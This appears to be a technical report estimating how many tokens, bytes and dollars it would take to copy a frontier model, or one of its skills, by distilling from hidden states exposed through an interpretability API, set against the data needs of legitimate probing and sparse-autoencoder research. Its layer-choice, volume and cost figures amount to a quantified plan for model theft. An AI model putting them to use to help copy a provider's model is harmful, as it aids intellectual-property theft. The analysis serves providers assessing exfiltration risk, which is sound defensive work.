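The constant α sets how much the second term counts. The hidden-state loss is usually a mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the student's numbers and the teacher's. If the teacher's hidden state starts with 2.0 and −1.0 and the student's starts with 1.5 and 0.0, the first two squared errors are 0.25 and 1.0.

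The hidden-state loss gives each matched layer its own target. With the output loss alone, the correction for an early layer has to pass back through every later layer, and many different changes could improve the output.

The student usually has fewer layers than the teacher, so the thief has to decide which teacher layer each student layer should match. *KDFP* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses evenly spaced teacher layers. A 42-layer student of Llama 3.1 405B would match layers 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 126, so the thief would need hidden states from only a third of the teacher's layers.

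The student's hidden state is usually narrower too, with for example 4,096 numbers to the teacher's 16,384, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The standard solution is a learned matrix that maps the student's hidden state to the teacher's width. For these widths, it would contain 67 million numbers. The thief trains the matrix along with the student and discards it afterwards. Swift and Psounis use one matrix for all layers. *MTA* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate one for each matched layer and replaces the squared error with cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes.

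Matching hidden states also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, since each hidden state belongs to one token. Pham and colleagues compare only methods that share this requirement. A thief whose model has a different vocabulary would have to retrain it with the provider's vocabulary or pair up the tokens approximately, and could lose some of the gain either way.

### Students made from the teacher's weights

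*A Token is Worth over 1,000 Tokens* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest claim in this literature, a thousandfold reduction in training tokens. The paper's 1.7-billion-parameter student, taught by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged 64.98 across nine benchmarks after 20 billion tokens, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 63.17 after 36 trillion. A 1.5-billion-parameter student taught by Llama 3.2 3B scored 63.48 after 10 billion tokens, compared with 60.50 for SmolLM2-1.7B after 11 trillion.

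The result held for a larger student. A 4-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 70.30, practically the same as Qwen3-4B, which had also trained on 36 trillion tokens. (Hao and colleagues give the student's total as 18 billion tokens in one place and 10 billion in another.)

Low-Rank Clone has two parts. The first multiplies each of the teacher's weight matrices by a smaller learned matrix to produce the student's weight matrix. Training changes only these learned matrices and some normalisation settings, so the student's weight matrices always depend on the teacher's. The second part is an activation loss, a squared error on seven sets of numbers in each layer: the queries, keys and values, two intermediate results inside the feed-forward network, and the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network. The student also learns from the teacher's output probabilities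 and from the text itself.

A thief can't carry out the first part, because it uses the teacher's weights. Those weights already hold the results of the teacher's own training, which for Llama 3.2 3B took 9 trillion tokens, and the student inherits much of this before it sees any text. The thousandfold figure is therefore very weak evidence about g, since it compares a student that starts with trillions of tokens' worth of learning with models that started with none.

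Benchmark averages may also overstate how closely the student matches the teacher. Hao and colleagues ran a separate test of factual questions, such as who the first emperor of ancient Rome was, to find out where the models store facts. The teacher scored 0.85 and the student 0.48.

A fairer comparison in the same paper is with Sheared Llama, an earlier method that also starts from the teacher's weights but removes the less useful parts and trains the rest. When both methods used Llama 2 7B as the teacher, Low-Rank Clone reached about the same average score on 10 billion tokens as Sheared Llama did on 50 billion, a fivefold saving rather than a thousandfold one. Hidden states can't account for all of that saving either, because the two methods also differ in how they use the teacher's weights and outputs.

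#### What the activation loss adds

Hao and colleagues trained students with and without the activation loss, keeping the rest of the method the same. The teacher was Llama 3.2 3B, and each run used 2.5 billion tokens. The student trained with the activation loss reached a text-prediction loss of 3.0 in less than half the time the other took. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring g, because both students started from the teacher's weights and learned from its outputs.

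A second comparison used a student trained in the style of TinyBERT, an older method. This student started from random weights and learned by matching attention activations and layer outputs. Low-Rank Clone reached the same loss about 2.7 times faster. Both students learned from activations, so the difference comes mostly from Low-Rank Clone starting with the teacher's weights.

These are ratios of training time, whereas a provider counts tokens. The two differ whenever one method processes tokens faster than the other:

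token ratio = time ratio × (slower learner's tokens per second ÷ faster learner's tokens per second)

On eight GPUs, Low-Rank Clone processed 84,000 tokens per second and the TinyBERT-style method 65,000. The 2.7-fold difference in time is therefore

2.7 × 65,000 ÷ 84,000 ≈ 2.1

in tokens. The TinyBERT-style student was slower partly because it needed more text and partly because it worked through the text more slowly.

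The correction goes the other way for the activation loss. Removing that loss saves some work on every token, so the student without it probably trained faster than 84,000 tokens per second. It can't have reached the 146,000 that Hao and colleagues measured for ordinary training, because the teacher still had to be run to obtain its outputs. If the student without the loss took twice as long, it would have used between 2 and 3.5 times as many tokens. The time saving was somewhat more than twofold, so the true figure could be slightly higher.

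Both comparisons stop early in training. The full method reached a loss of about 2.64 after 2.5 billion tokens, well below the 3.0 at which Hao and colleagues compared speeds. Hidden states can help a student a lot at the start of training but much less later.

The activation loss also uses signals other than hidden states. When Hao and colleagues dropped all the attention signals, the student fell behind at first but gradually caught up. Dropping the feed-forward signals did lasting damage. Dropping a single signal had less effect. Removing the most important one, an intermediate result inside the feed-forward network, raised the final loss from 2.639 to 2.677, and removing the queries or the keys lowered it very slightly.

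For Llama 3.1 405B, the seven signals would total 157,696 numbers per layer, nearly ten times the size of the hidden state, and 39.7 MB per token across all layers. Someone who receives only the hidden state at the end of each layer can subtract each state from the next to get the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs, but can't get the other five signals. So g may be lower for hidden states alone than this experiment suggests.

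Careful selection of text cut the tokens needed by about as much. Hao and colleagues kept only passages that an automatic filter rated highly for educational value, and a student trained on 10 billion tokens of that text scored 62.48. A student trained on 20 billion tokens of a different, less selective mixture scored 62.12. A thief could use both techniques, so a provider that allows for g but assumes average text could overestimate how many tokens a copy requires.

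#### Converting a model to a new architecture

Researchers also match hidden states when they replace a transformer's attention with a mechanism that needs less compute, and this takes even fewer tokens. Bick and colleagues (2024) used a method called MOHAWK to convert Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, into a state-space model, a different type of network, with 3 billion tokens. They first trained the new components to imitate the original attention, then matched each layer's output, and finally distilled the whole model. Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005 per cent of the teachers' training tokens.

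In both cases most of the student is copied from the teacher. Bick and colleagues copied the feed-forward networks, the embeddings and the output matrix. Goldstein and colleagues copied the feed-forward networks and started the new attention weights from the old ones. The student has to relearn how to move information between tokens, but it starts with most of the teacher's knowledge. A thief without the weights would therefore need far more than 700 million tokens. RADLADS does show that matching hidden states works with a 72-billion-parameter teacher, ten times larger than any other teacher whose hidden states were used in these experiments.

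### Students with weights of their own

A serious competitor would most likely start with a model it already owns. Swift and Psounis tested a similar case, in which the student, Pythia 1.4B, kept its pretrained weights and learned from Pythia 2.8B on 100 million tokens of educational web text. They compared training on the text alone, distillation from outputs, distillation that also matched hidden states, and their own method, KDFP, which adds matching of attention and feed-forward outputs. They repeated the experiment with a larger teacher and with five times as much text. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, as percentages.

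| How the student trained | 100M tokens, 2.8B teacher | 100M tokens, 6.9B teacher | 500M tokens, 2.8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no teacher | 42.27 | – | 42.63 |
| Teacher's outputs | 42.32 | 42.32 | 42.07 |
| Outputs and hidden states | 42.91 | 42.84 | 42.66 |
| KDFP | 43.58 | 43.03 | 42.64 |

Before any of this training, the student scored 42.36.

The table can't be used to estimate g, because the output-only student got worse with more text and finished below where it had started. If more tokens don't improve that student, no number of them will bring it level with the student given hidden states, and the ratio that defines g has no meaning. The student with hidden states did score higher after 100 million tokens than the output-only student did after 500 million, but that doesn't show that g is more than 5.

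The differences are also small enough that some could be due to chance. At 500 million tokens, both students that matched activations did about as well as one with no teacher. All the students scored between 23 and 24 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would give 25, so the test is almost useless for comparing them.

About a third of KDFP's lead over the output-only student at 100 million tokens comes from one trivia test. The student answered 7.6 per cent of the questions correctly before training and the same share after KDFP, but only 3.9 per cent after output-only distillation. On that test, matching activations prevented forgetting but added no new knowledge. KDFP also uses a different output loss from the other two methods, so some of its lead may come from that loss rather than from matching activations.

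The larger teacher didn't help. Swift and Psounis suggest that its hidden states were harder to learn from because they were twice as wide as the student's, whereas the smaller teacher's were only 25 per cent wider. If a student of width 4,096 learned from Llama 3.1 405B, the teacher's hidden states would be four times as wide as the student's.

Students made by removing layers from the teacher performed very poorly after so little training. Even a model's owner has to do more than delete parts of it to get a good student on that amount of training.

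#### When more training doesn't help

Pham and colleagues also worked with existing small models, but taught them to follow instructions. They used three teachers with 1.5 to 6.7 billion parameters and trained the students on about 15,000 instructions with answers. They scored the students by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the student's answer.

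For a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student, adding a hidden-state loss to an output-only method called DistiLLM raised the average score from 20.21 to 20.55. The full method, MTA, raised it to 21.45 by adding a second loss, which compares the distances between words and phrases within a layer of the teacher with the same distances in the student. This loss uses the same hidden states, so the thief would get this improvement without requesting more data. MTA improved on DistiLLM by about as much with the other two teachers, by 1.21 points with Qwen1.5 1.8B and 0.99 with OPT 6.7B.

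Pham and colleagues also checked whether longer training could replace the hidden states. DistiLLM made five passes through the data in the main experiment. It scored 20.27 after ten passes and 20.26 after fifteen. Tripling the training therefore closed almost none of the gap. The extra passes reused the same 15,000 examples, so the experiment can't show how many new examples would have closed it, and it can't establish that g is well above 3. Egress depends on the number of new examples, because a thief can save hidden states once and train on them as often as necessary.

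The GPT-2 student, which has 12 layers, did best when it matched three. Matching four or five gave slightly lower scores, and Pham and colleagues suggest that neighbouring layers contain much the same information. A provider therefore can't rule out distillation when a customer requests only some of the layers.

### How the need for tokens grows with the student

All these students were small. The best evidence on what happens as students grow comes from distillation on outputs alone. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on as many as 512 billion tokens. They start from the usual formula for how well a model predicts text after ordinary training:

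loss = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Among them, α is an exponent, unrelated to the weight on the hidden-state loss, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. A larger model reduces the first term in the brackets and more text reduces the second, so it makes sense to increase both together. A common rule is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 140 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter student and 1.4 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter one. Developers often train small models on far more than this, because a small model costs less to run and the savings cover the cost of the extra training.

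Suppose that hidden states make every token worth g tokens, so that gD replaces D in the formula. The formula then suggests that the student improves a lot when D is small, because the second term is large, but only a little when D is already large, because the student's size limits its quality. The learning curve is nearly flat at large D, so a tiny difference in loss can correspond to a large ratio of token counts. This is why experiments that compare scores at a single point, such as those of Swift and Psounis and of Pham and colleagues, can't determine g.

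Busbridge and colleagues found that a student distilled from a model's outputs beats one trained on ordinary text only up to a certain number of tokens, which rises with the student's size. Their experiments didn't include hidden states, but the advantage of that richer signal probably also shrinks as the number of tokens grows. If so, a thief training a general student on trillions of tokens should gain proportionally less from hidden states than one who collects a few billion tokens to transfer a single skill.

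They also studied the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse because a stronger teacher's predictions are harder to imitate. In their results, a teacher's size and training affect the student only through how well the teacher predicts text. A 7-billion-parameter student might therefore learn more from a weaker model than from a frontier model. The capacity gap is less of a problem for a competitor that already has a large, capable model, and that model's hidden states are also likely to be closer in width to the teacher's.

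### Evidence from reasoning traces

The newest evidence on richer training signals concerns text. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of a model's chain of thought. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an internal study of how much more a student learns from the full chain of thought. Each training run started from the same pretrained student. The baseline student trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and teacher's tool use that a user would see. The other student had the exact reasoning.

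OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, and that the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after the initial fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computing power OpenAI tested, and the student trained on summaries did better at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and that the computing power was what the student could use while answering. Perhaps exact reasoning teaches a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computing power to do so.

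These results compare scores, not the number of tokens each student needed, so they give no value for g. They suggest that a head start from a richer signal can shrink, or even reverse, once the student begins reinforcement learning. A thief who wanted a coding skill would almost certainly add reinforcement learning after distillation. If the advantage of hidden states fades in the same way, they would improve the final model less than a test straight after distillation implied.

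### A range for g

The table lists the results by what they imply about g. Only the third row isolates the effect of activations and gives it as a ratio.

| Experiment | Teacher size | Tokens | Measured gain | Teacher's weights used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, against models trained from scratch | 3B to 7B | 10 to 20 billion | Similar scores to models trained on 1 to 36 trillion tokens | Yes |
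| Hao and colleagues, against Sheared Llama | 7B | 10 billion against 50 billion | 5 times fewer tokens | Yes, by both |
| Hao and colleagues, with and without the activation loss | 3B | Up to 2.5 billion | More than 2 times faster; roughly 2 to 3.5 times fewer tokens | Yes, by both |
| Hao and colleagues, against a TinyBERT-style student | 3B | Up to 2.5 billion | 2.7 times faster; about 2.1 times fewer tokens | Only by Low-Rank Clone |
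| Swift and Psounis, hidden states against outputs alone | 2.8B | 100 million | 0.6 points (KDFP: 1.3) | No |
| Swift and Psounis, the same with more text | 2.8B | 500 million | 0.6 points (KDFP: 0.6); none over ordinary training | No |
| Pham and colleagues, GPT-2 student | 1.5B | About 15,000 examples, repeated | 0.34 points from the hidden-state loss, 1.24 from the full method | No |
| Bick and colleagues (MOHAWK) | 1.3B | 3 billion | No separate figure for hidden states | Yes, most of them |
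| Goldstein and colleagues (RADLADS) | 7B to 72B | 350 to 700 million | No separate figure for hidden states | Yes, most of them |
| Busbridge and colleagues, outputs only | Up to 7.75B in the main series | Up to 512 billion | Better than ordinary training only below a threshold | No |
| OpenAI, exact reasoning against summaries | A frontier model; size not public | Not public | Usually better at first; later only with the most computing power | No |

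A defensible range for g is 1 to 5, with 2 as the working estimate. The bottom of the range comes from Swift and Psounis, who found that matching hidden states gained nothing over ordinary training at 500 million tokens. The working estimate is the low end of what the activation loss saved in Low-Rank Clone. The low end seems right because that student had the teacher's weights and several signals besides hidden states, and because the comparison came early in training, when the gain is probably greatest.

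The top of the range is the fivefold saving over Sheared Llama. Other improvements account for part of that saving, so it should overstate how much hidden states contribute. It also leaves some room for better methods and for a thief who would otherwise train on plain text. A provider that wants a harsher test could try g = 10, but none of these experiments supports a figure that high for a student without the teacher's weights.

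These experiments were much smaller than a real theft would be. Llama 3.1 405B is about 60 times larger than the largest teacher in the experiments where the student had its own weights, and more than 100 times larger than the teacher behind the working estimate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is four times larger than Llama 3.1 405B. The amount of text differs even more, since the activation-loss comparison used 2.5 billion tokens and a general student of frontier quality would need trillions.

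It isn't clear whether g would rise or fall at that scale. A larger teacher supplies more numbers per token and contains more information that a student wouldn't learn from ordinary text, which should raise g. Longer training and a wider gap between teacher and student should lower it. The owner of a large open model could settle much of this by training two students of about 10 billion parameters on the outputs of a 400-billion-parameter teacher, without building either student from the teacher's weights. One student would also learn to match the teacher's hidden states, and the owner would record how many tokens each student needed to reach several fixed levels of quality.

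## Tokens, bytes and transfer time for each kind of theft

The volume of a theft follows from two short formulas:

tokens with hidden states = tokens needed with outputs alone ÷ g

bytes = tokens with hidden states × bytes per token

Suppose a student model needs 200 million tokens of ordinary output to learn a skill. If also seeing hidden states halves that number (g = 2), it needs 100 million. Hidden states from four layers of Llama 3.1 405B take up 131 KB per token, so the thief would receive 13 TB. Every total below assumes a number of tokens, which is the uncertain part of the calculation.

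### How many tokens each theft needs

Recovering the weights takes at least about 197,000 tokens (the counting floor), but no known method comes close to that minimum for a model of this size.

Published collections of reasoning traces give a rough range for how many tokens it takes to copy a single skill. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists three collections of 817 to 1,000 worked solutions, each totaling 5 to 10 million tokens. Sets this small probably work only when the student model already has most of the skill. *Compress-Distill* (2026) kept 283,335 correct solutions from Qwen3.5-397B, mostly to medical and mathematical questions. These total about 700 million tokens, based on the number of solutions in each category and their average length. The training set in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) has 906 million tokens of chat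 with reasoning. An assumption of 200 million tokens for copying from outputs alone falls well inside this range.

A general student needs far more. Hao and colleagues used 10 to 20 billion tokens to train students built from a teacher's weights, and *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) used 94 billion to retrain its Minitron models, which also began as cut-down versions of a larger model. Even 94 billion may not be enough. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a later Minitron model that had lost half its layers and then been trained on about that many tokens. The model kept 49 per cent of the original's accuracy in school mathematics and 34 per cent in programming, though it had not yet gone through later training stages that might have restored more of that accuracy.

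The low estimate for a general student trained on outputs alone is therefore 20 billion tokens, which is optimistic for the thief. The high estimate is 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter for a student with 7 billion parameters.

A working estimate of g = 2 may also be too generous for a general student. In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained students of 123 and 735 million parameters from random weights, on up to 168 billion tokens. The teacher had 3.4 billion parameters, and in some runs the students were also trained to match the hidden state of its middle layer. With the best settings for each method, the larger student reached a text-prediction loss of 2.639 without a teacher, 2.609 with the teacher's outputs and 2.607 with hidden states as well. Adding hidden states reduced the loss by about a fifteenth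 as much as adding the outputs had, and did not consistently improve benchmark scores.

That puts g close to 1 for such students, although matching more than one layer might have helped more. The high estimate below uses g = 1. The low estimate keeps g = 2, because a provider judging its exposure should consider the case where the thief needs fewer tokens.

The thief also has to choose how many layers to take. *DistillLens* (2026) matches the next-token predictions read out of intermediate hidden states. Its scores levelled off and dipped slightly between two and four layers, and the final method uses five. Pham and colleagues got their best result with three. Four layers is therefore a reasonable assumption for a thief who wants to limit the amount of data.

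### Totals for the reference model

The times assume a link that runs constantly at 10 gigabits per second, with 16-bit numbers and no compression.

| Aim | Tokens with outputs alone (assumed) | g (assumed) | Tokens with hidden states | Four layers | All 126 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, at the counting floor | – | – | 197,000 | – | 812 GB, 11 minutes |
| One skill | 200 million | 2 | 100 million | 13 TB, 3 hours | 413 TB, 4 days |
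| General student, low estimate | 20 billion | 2 | 10 billion | 1.3 PB, 12 days | 41 PB, 382 days |
| General student, high estimate | 140 billion | 1 | 140 billion | 18 PB, 170 days | 578 PB, 15 years |

Copying one skill using the hidden states from four layers is the most practical theft in the table. The data would fit on a single large hard drive, and a thief could transfer it in an evening. For the smallest reasoning collection, about 5 million tokens, the hidden states from four layers would take 660 GB, less than the weight file.

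Training a general student on hidden states from all layers is close to impractical over a link of this speed. Compressing the data tenfold before transfer would cut the low estimate to 4.1 PB and 38 days, but taking fewer layers reduces the data more and needs no special software.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from the low estimate of 1.3 PB for a general student with four layers, and changes one input at a time.

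| Input | Values tried | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with outputs alone | 200 million / 20 billion / 140 billion | 13 TB / 1.3 PB / 9.2 PB |
| g | 1 / 2 / 10 | 2.6 PB / 1.3 PB / 0.26 PB |
| Layers | 1 / 4 / 42 / 126 | 0.33 PB / 1.3 PB / 14 PB / 41 PB |
| Width | 7,168 / 16,384 | 0.57 PB / 1.3 PB |
| Bits per number | 8 / 16 / 32 | 0.66 PB / 1.3 PB / 2.6 PB |
| Share of tokens with hidden states | 10% / 100% | 0.13 PB / 1.3 PB |

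The total depends most on the thief's aim, which sets the number of tokens. Going from one skill to the high estimate for a general student multiplies the total by 700. The number of layers has the next largest effect, a factor of 126. The uncertainty about g matters much less, since even g = 10 reduces the total only fivefold.

The last row comes from one of the methods that Guigon and colleagues tested. They first trained the lower half of the student to match the teacher's middle layer, then switched to ordinary distillation. The first phase used 1 to 5 per cent of the computing budget and less than half as much computation per token as the second, so it covered at most about a tenth of the tokens.

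A thief could use this approach by requesting one layer's hidden states for 2 billion tokens and only outputs for another 18 billion. The hidden states would come to 66 TB, or 15 hours of transfer, a twentieth of the low estimate. But the benefit in these experiments was tiny.

### Fewer tokens but far more bytes

Hidden states from four layers of Llama take about 33,000 times as many bytes per token as text, and those from all layers take about a million times as many. Hidden states would reduce the total bytes only if g were larger than these factors. A realistic g is between 1 and 5, so a thief limited mainly by bandwidth would do better to take text. The 20 billion tokens in the low estimate come to 80 GB as text, a tenth the size of the weight file, and would cross the same link in about a minute.

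Log-probabilities also take up much less space than hidden states. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) ran a teacher model once and saved its 100 most likely next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. A student trained on the saved values reached almost the same training loss as one trained on the running teacher. At 2 bytes per probability and 4 bytes per token ID, the saved values take 600 bytes per position, or 12 TB for 20 billion tokens. A thief who could get this many log-probabilities would have little reason to collect petabytes of hidden states.

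Ryskulov and colleagues got their best student by adding a hidden-state loss, but a student trained on that loss alone collapsed. Even with the hidden states, a thief would therefore need the teacher's outputs.

Developers with full access to their own teachers often don't use hidden states either. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral pruned a larger model and trained the resulting smaller models on the larger one's logits. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* recommends using logits alone unless the student has far fewer layers than the teacher. That exception would cover a thief copying a 126-layer model into a 42-layer student.

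Hidden states are more useful to a thief when tokens are scarce. A thief who wants a specialised skill may have only a few thousand good problems to send, and Pham and colleagues found that repeating the same examples soon stops helping. A limit on queries has a similar effect. If a provider allowed 10 million tokens a day, collecting 200 million tokens of output would take 20 days. With hidden states and g = 2, the thief would need half as many tokens, which would take 10 days. A programme that limits tokens but not bytes therefore gives a thief a reason to ask for hidden states.

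Another possible advantage of stealing hidden states is that the thief can learn from prompts too. A customer who buys text learns from the tokens the model writes, but the model also computes hidden states for every token it reads. A thief could send in existing text and collect the hidden states for every token without having the model generate any.

### What the queries and storage would cost

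Llama 3.1 405B costs $2.40 per million tokens on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to LLM Reference's *Llama 3.1 405B Instruct* (2026). Price Per Token's *Llama 3.1 405B (base) API Pricing 2026* (2026) lists the base version at $4 per million. Closed flagship models cost more. Willison (2026), a developer who tracks prices on his blog, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

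These prices are for text, and returning hidden states shouldn't add much to the provider's computing costs. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) exported hidden states from every layer of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, which slowed a moderately loaded service by about 6 per cent. The slowdown was larger when the models only read prompts, at 13 to 32 per cent with a small set of recording points, because reading produces hidden states faster than writing does. Recording everything, including attention patterns, overwhelmed the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine, and the work took about seven to eight times as long.

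Storage has become expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* listed a 24 TB hard drive at $500 in January 2026, or $21 per terabyte. Gear Live's *A 2TB SSD Now Costs $400* (2026) reported that an 8 TB drive cost about $400 by September, or $50 per terabyte. The table uses these two prices per terabyte as its range and leaves out servers, electricity and spare copies.

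| Aim | Queries at Llama prices | Queries at flagship prices | Storing four layers | Storing all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, 100 million tokens | $240–400 | $800–4,000 | $270–660 | $8,600–21,000 |
| General student, 10 billion tokens | $24,000–40,000 | $80,000–400,000 | $27,000–66,000 | $0.9–2.1 million |
| General student, 140 billion tokens | $340,000–560,000 | $1.1–5.6 million | $380,000–920,000 | $12–29 million |

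Storing four layers costs about as much as the queries at Llama prices, and storing all layers costs at least 20 times as much. The drives might also be hard to find, since 41 PB would fill about 1,700 drives of 24 TB each. In *AI Data Centers Are Now Spiking Hard Drive Prices*, Tangermann quotes the chief executive of drive maker Western Digital as saying the company was "pretty much sold out for calendar 2026". A thief could avoid storage by training on the data as it arrives and then deleting it, but would have to request it again for every further training run.

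Whether hidden states save money depends on the price of a token (p) and the cost of storing its hidden states (s). A thief who uses outputs alone pays for g tokens where one who also uses hidden states pays for one token and its storage, so hidden states are cheaper if

(g − 1) × p > s

For a million tokens, s is between $2.70 and $6.60 with four layers and between $86 and $206 with all layers. At g = 2, using four layers saves money at a price of $8, but using all layers loses money even at $40. At g = 1, hidden states never save money on this measure.

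The formula assumes that input and output tokens have the same price, but output from flagship models costs five times as much as input. Buying 20 billion output tokens would cost $800,000. Sending in 10 billion tokens of existing text and storing the hidden states from four layers would cost between $107,000 and $146,000, mostly because input is cheaper. This is probably the best financial case for using hidden states, but it wouldn't work well for copying a reasoning skill, because the thief would still have to pay for the model's reasoning as output.

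None of these sums would deter a company able to train large models. Running Llama on 10 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, at two per parameter per token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the model's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly 5,000 times as many.

### Compared with stealing the weight file

Llama's weights take up 812 GB, and a thief who copied them would have the model itself after 11 minutes, without having to train a student. Under the low estimate, training a general student requires 1,600 times as much data if it uses hidden states from four layers, and 51,000 times as much if it uses all layers. The student would probably be worse than the original. Copying one skill from four layers requires 16 times as much data as copying the weights.

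The gap is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The hidden states from all layers for 10 billion tokens would take 8.7 PB, about 2,700 times the size of the 3.2 TB weight file.

Anyone able to take either the weights or the hidden states would therefore take the weights. But stealing the weights means getting into the machines that hold them, whereas collecting hidden states could require only an approved research account. A researcher with such an account may have no way to reach the weights, so the size of the gap doesn't show that they would be unlikely to copy hidden states.

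Open models do more to reduce the value of this route. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. According to Willison, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who has such a model's weights can record as many of its hidden states as they want on their own machines, with no provider to notice. A thief would gain from a closed model's hidden states only if that model is clearly better than the best open one.

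## How much activation data interpretability research uses

To judge whether 13 TB of hidden states is suspicious, a provider must know how much data legitimate interpretability research needs. The amount ranges from a few hundred tokens to many billions, depending on the method.

The data volumes in this section estimate what each experiment would need if it were run on a frontier-sized model, Llama 3.1 405B, which produces 32.8 KB per token per layer at 16 bits per number. Most of the researchers studied much smaller models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, far behind the best open models.

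### Probes, steering vectors and patching

A linear probe tests whether a hidden state contains a particular piece of information, such as whether a text is in French. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known answers, usually for one layer at a time.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used probes to study the part of a hidden state that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which left about 247,000 hidden states per layer. They fitted the probes on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000. The probes explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the size of the autoencoder's error.

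For Llama, 247,000 hidden states from one layer take up 8.1 GB. A wider model needs more examples because the probe has more weights to fit. Engels and colleagues considered 150,000 examples enough because their models were at most 5,000 dimensions wide, which gave at least 30 examples per weight. The same ratio at Llama's width would take about 490,000 examples, or 16 GB.

If the probe is fitted on the provider's machines, only the probe's weights have to leave, and those take up 33 KB. Engels and colleagues also used a larger probe to predict the autoencoder's whole error vector. At Llama's width, that probe would need a matrix of 268 million weights, or 537 MB.

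A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the hidden state while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × steering vector

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models describes a Qwen model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team found a strongly active direction associated with Chinese and suppressed it with a negative strength, and the Chinese text disappeared.

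Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the average activations for examples that show a behaviour with those for examples that don't. With 1,000 prompts of each kind and one hidden state per prompt, the data would total 66 MB. The resulting vector is the size of one hidden state.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two similar prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. This helps locate the layers and tokens that the answer depends on. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the method on 32 sentences from a standard test in which the model must work out which of two people receives an object. At an assumed 20 tokens per sentence, the hidden states from all of Llama's layers would take 2.6 GB. But researchers often record only how much the model prefers one name to the other, which takes 8 KB at one number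 per sentence and layer.

Steering and patching use little data, but they require permission to edit hidden states. Probing requires only permission to read them, but it can produce a lot of data when a study compares every layer. The 247,000 tokens from Engels and colleagues would then produce 1.0 TB, more than Llama's weight file, and would exceed the counting floor of 197,000 tokens. An ordinary academic study can exceed that floor without bringing anyone close to recovering the weights.

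### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each hidden state into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a language or a type of fraud. An SAE needs far more data than a probe because it has to learn whatever the text contains, while a probe detects one thing the researcher has chosen in advance.

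In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) collected 5 million hidden states from the middle layer of each of ten models, which is near the lower end of the range. The largest model was Llama 3.1 70B. The same number of hidden states from the reference model would take up 164 GB. They trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. Each training run drew about 82 million samples from the 5 million saved hidden states, so it used each one about 16 times. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most to the model's predictions didn't reappear in a second SAE.

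Using a trained SAE takes less data than training one. Delisle and Tan set aside 32,768 tokens to rank features by importance, 500,000 to write descriptions of them and another 500,000 to test the descriptions. The activations for 500,000 tokens from one layer of Llama take up 16 GB.

Other projects use much more. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares five kinds of SAE on one billion tokens from a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B. Activations for the same number of tokens from one layer of Llama would come to 33 TB. For Google's Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens, those with a million features on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. At Llama's width, these would come to 131, 524 and 262 TB per layer.

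Researchers use this much data partly because many features are rare. If a concept appears once in every 10 million tokens, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens gets 5 examples of it, and one trained on 8 billion gets 800.

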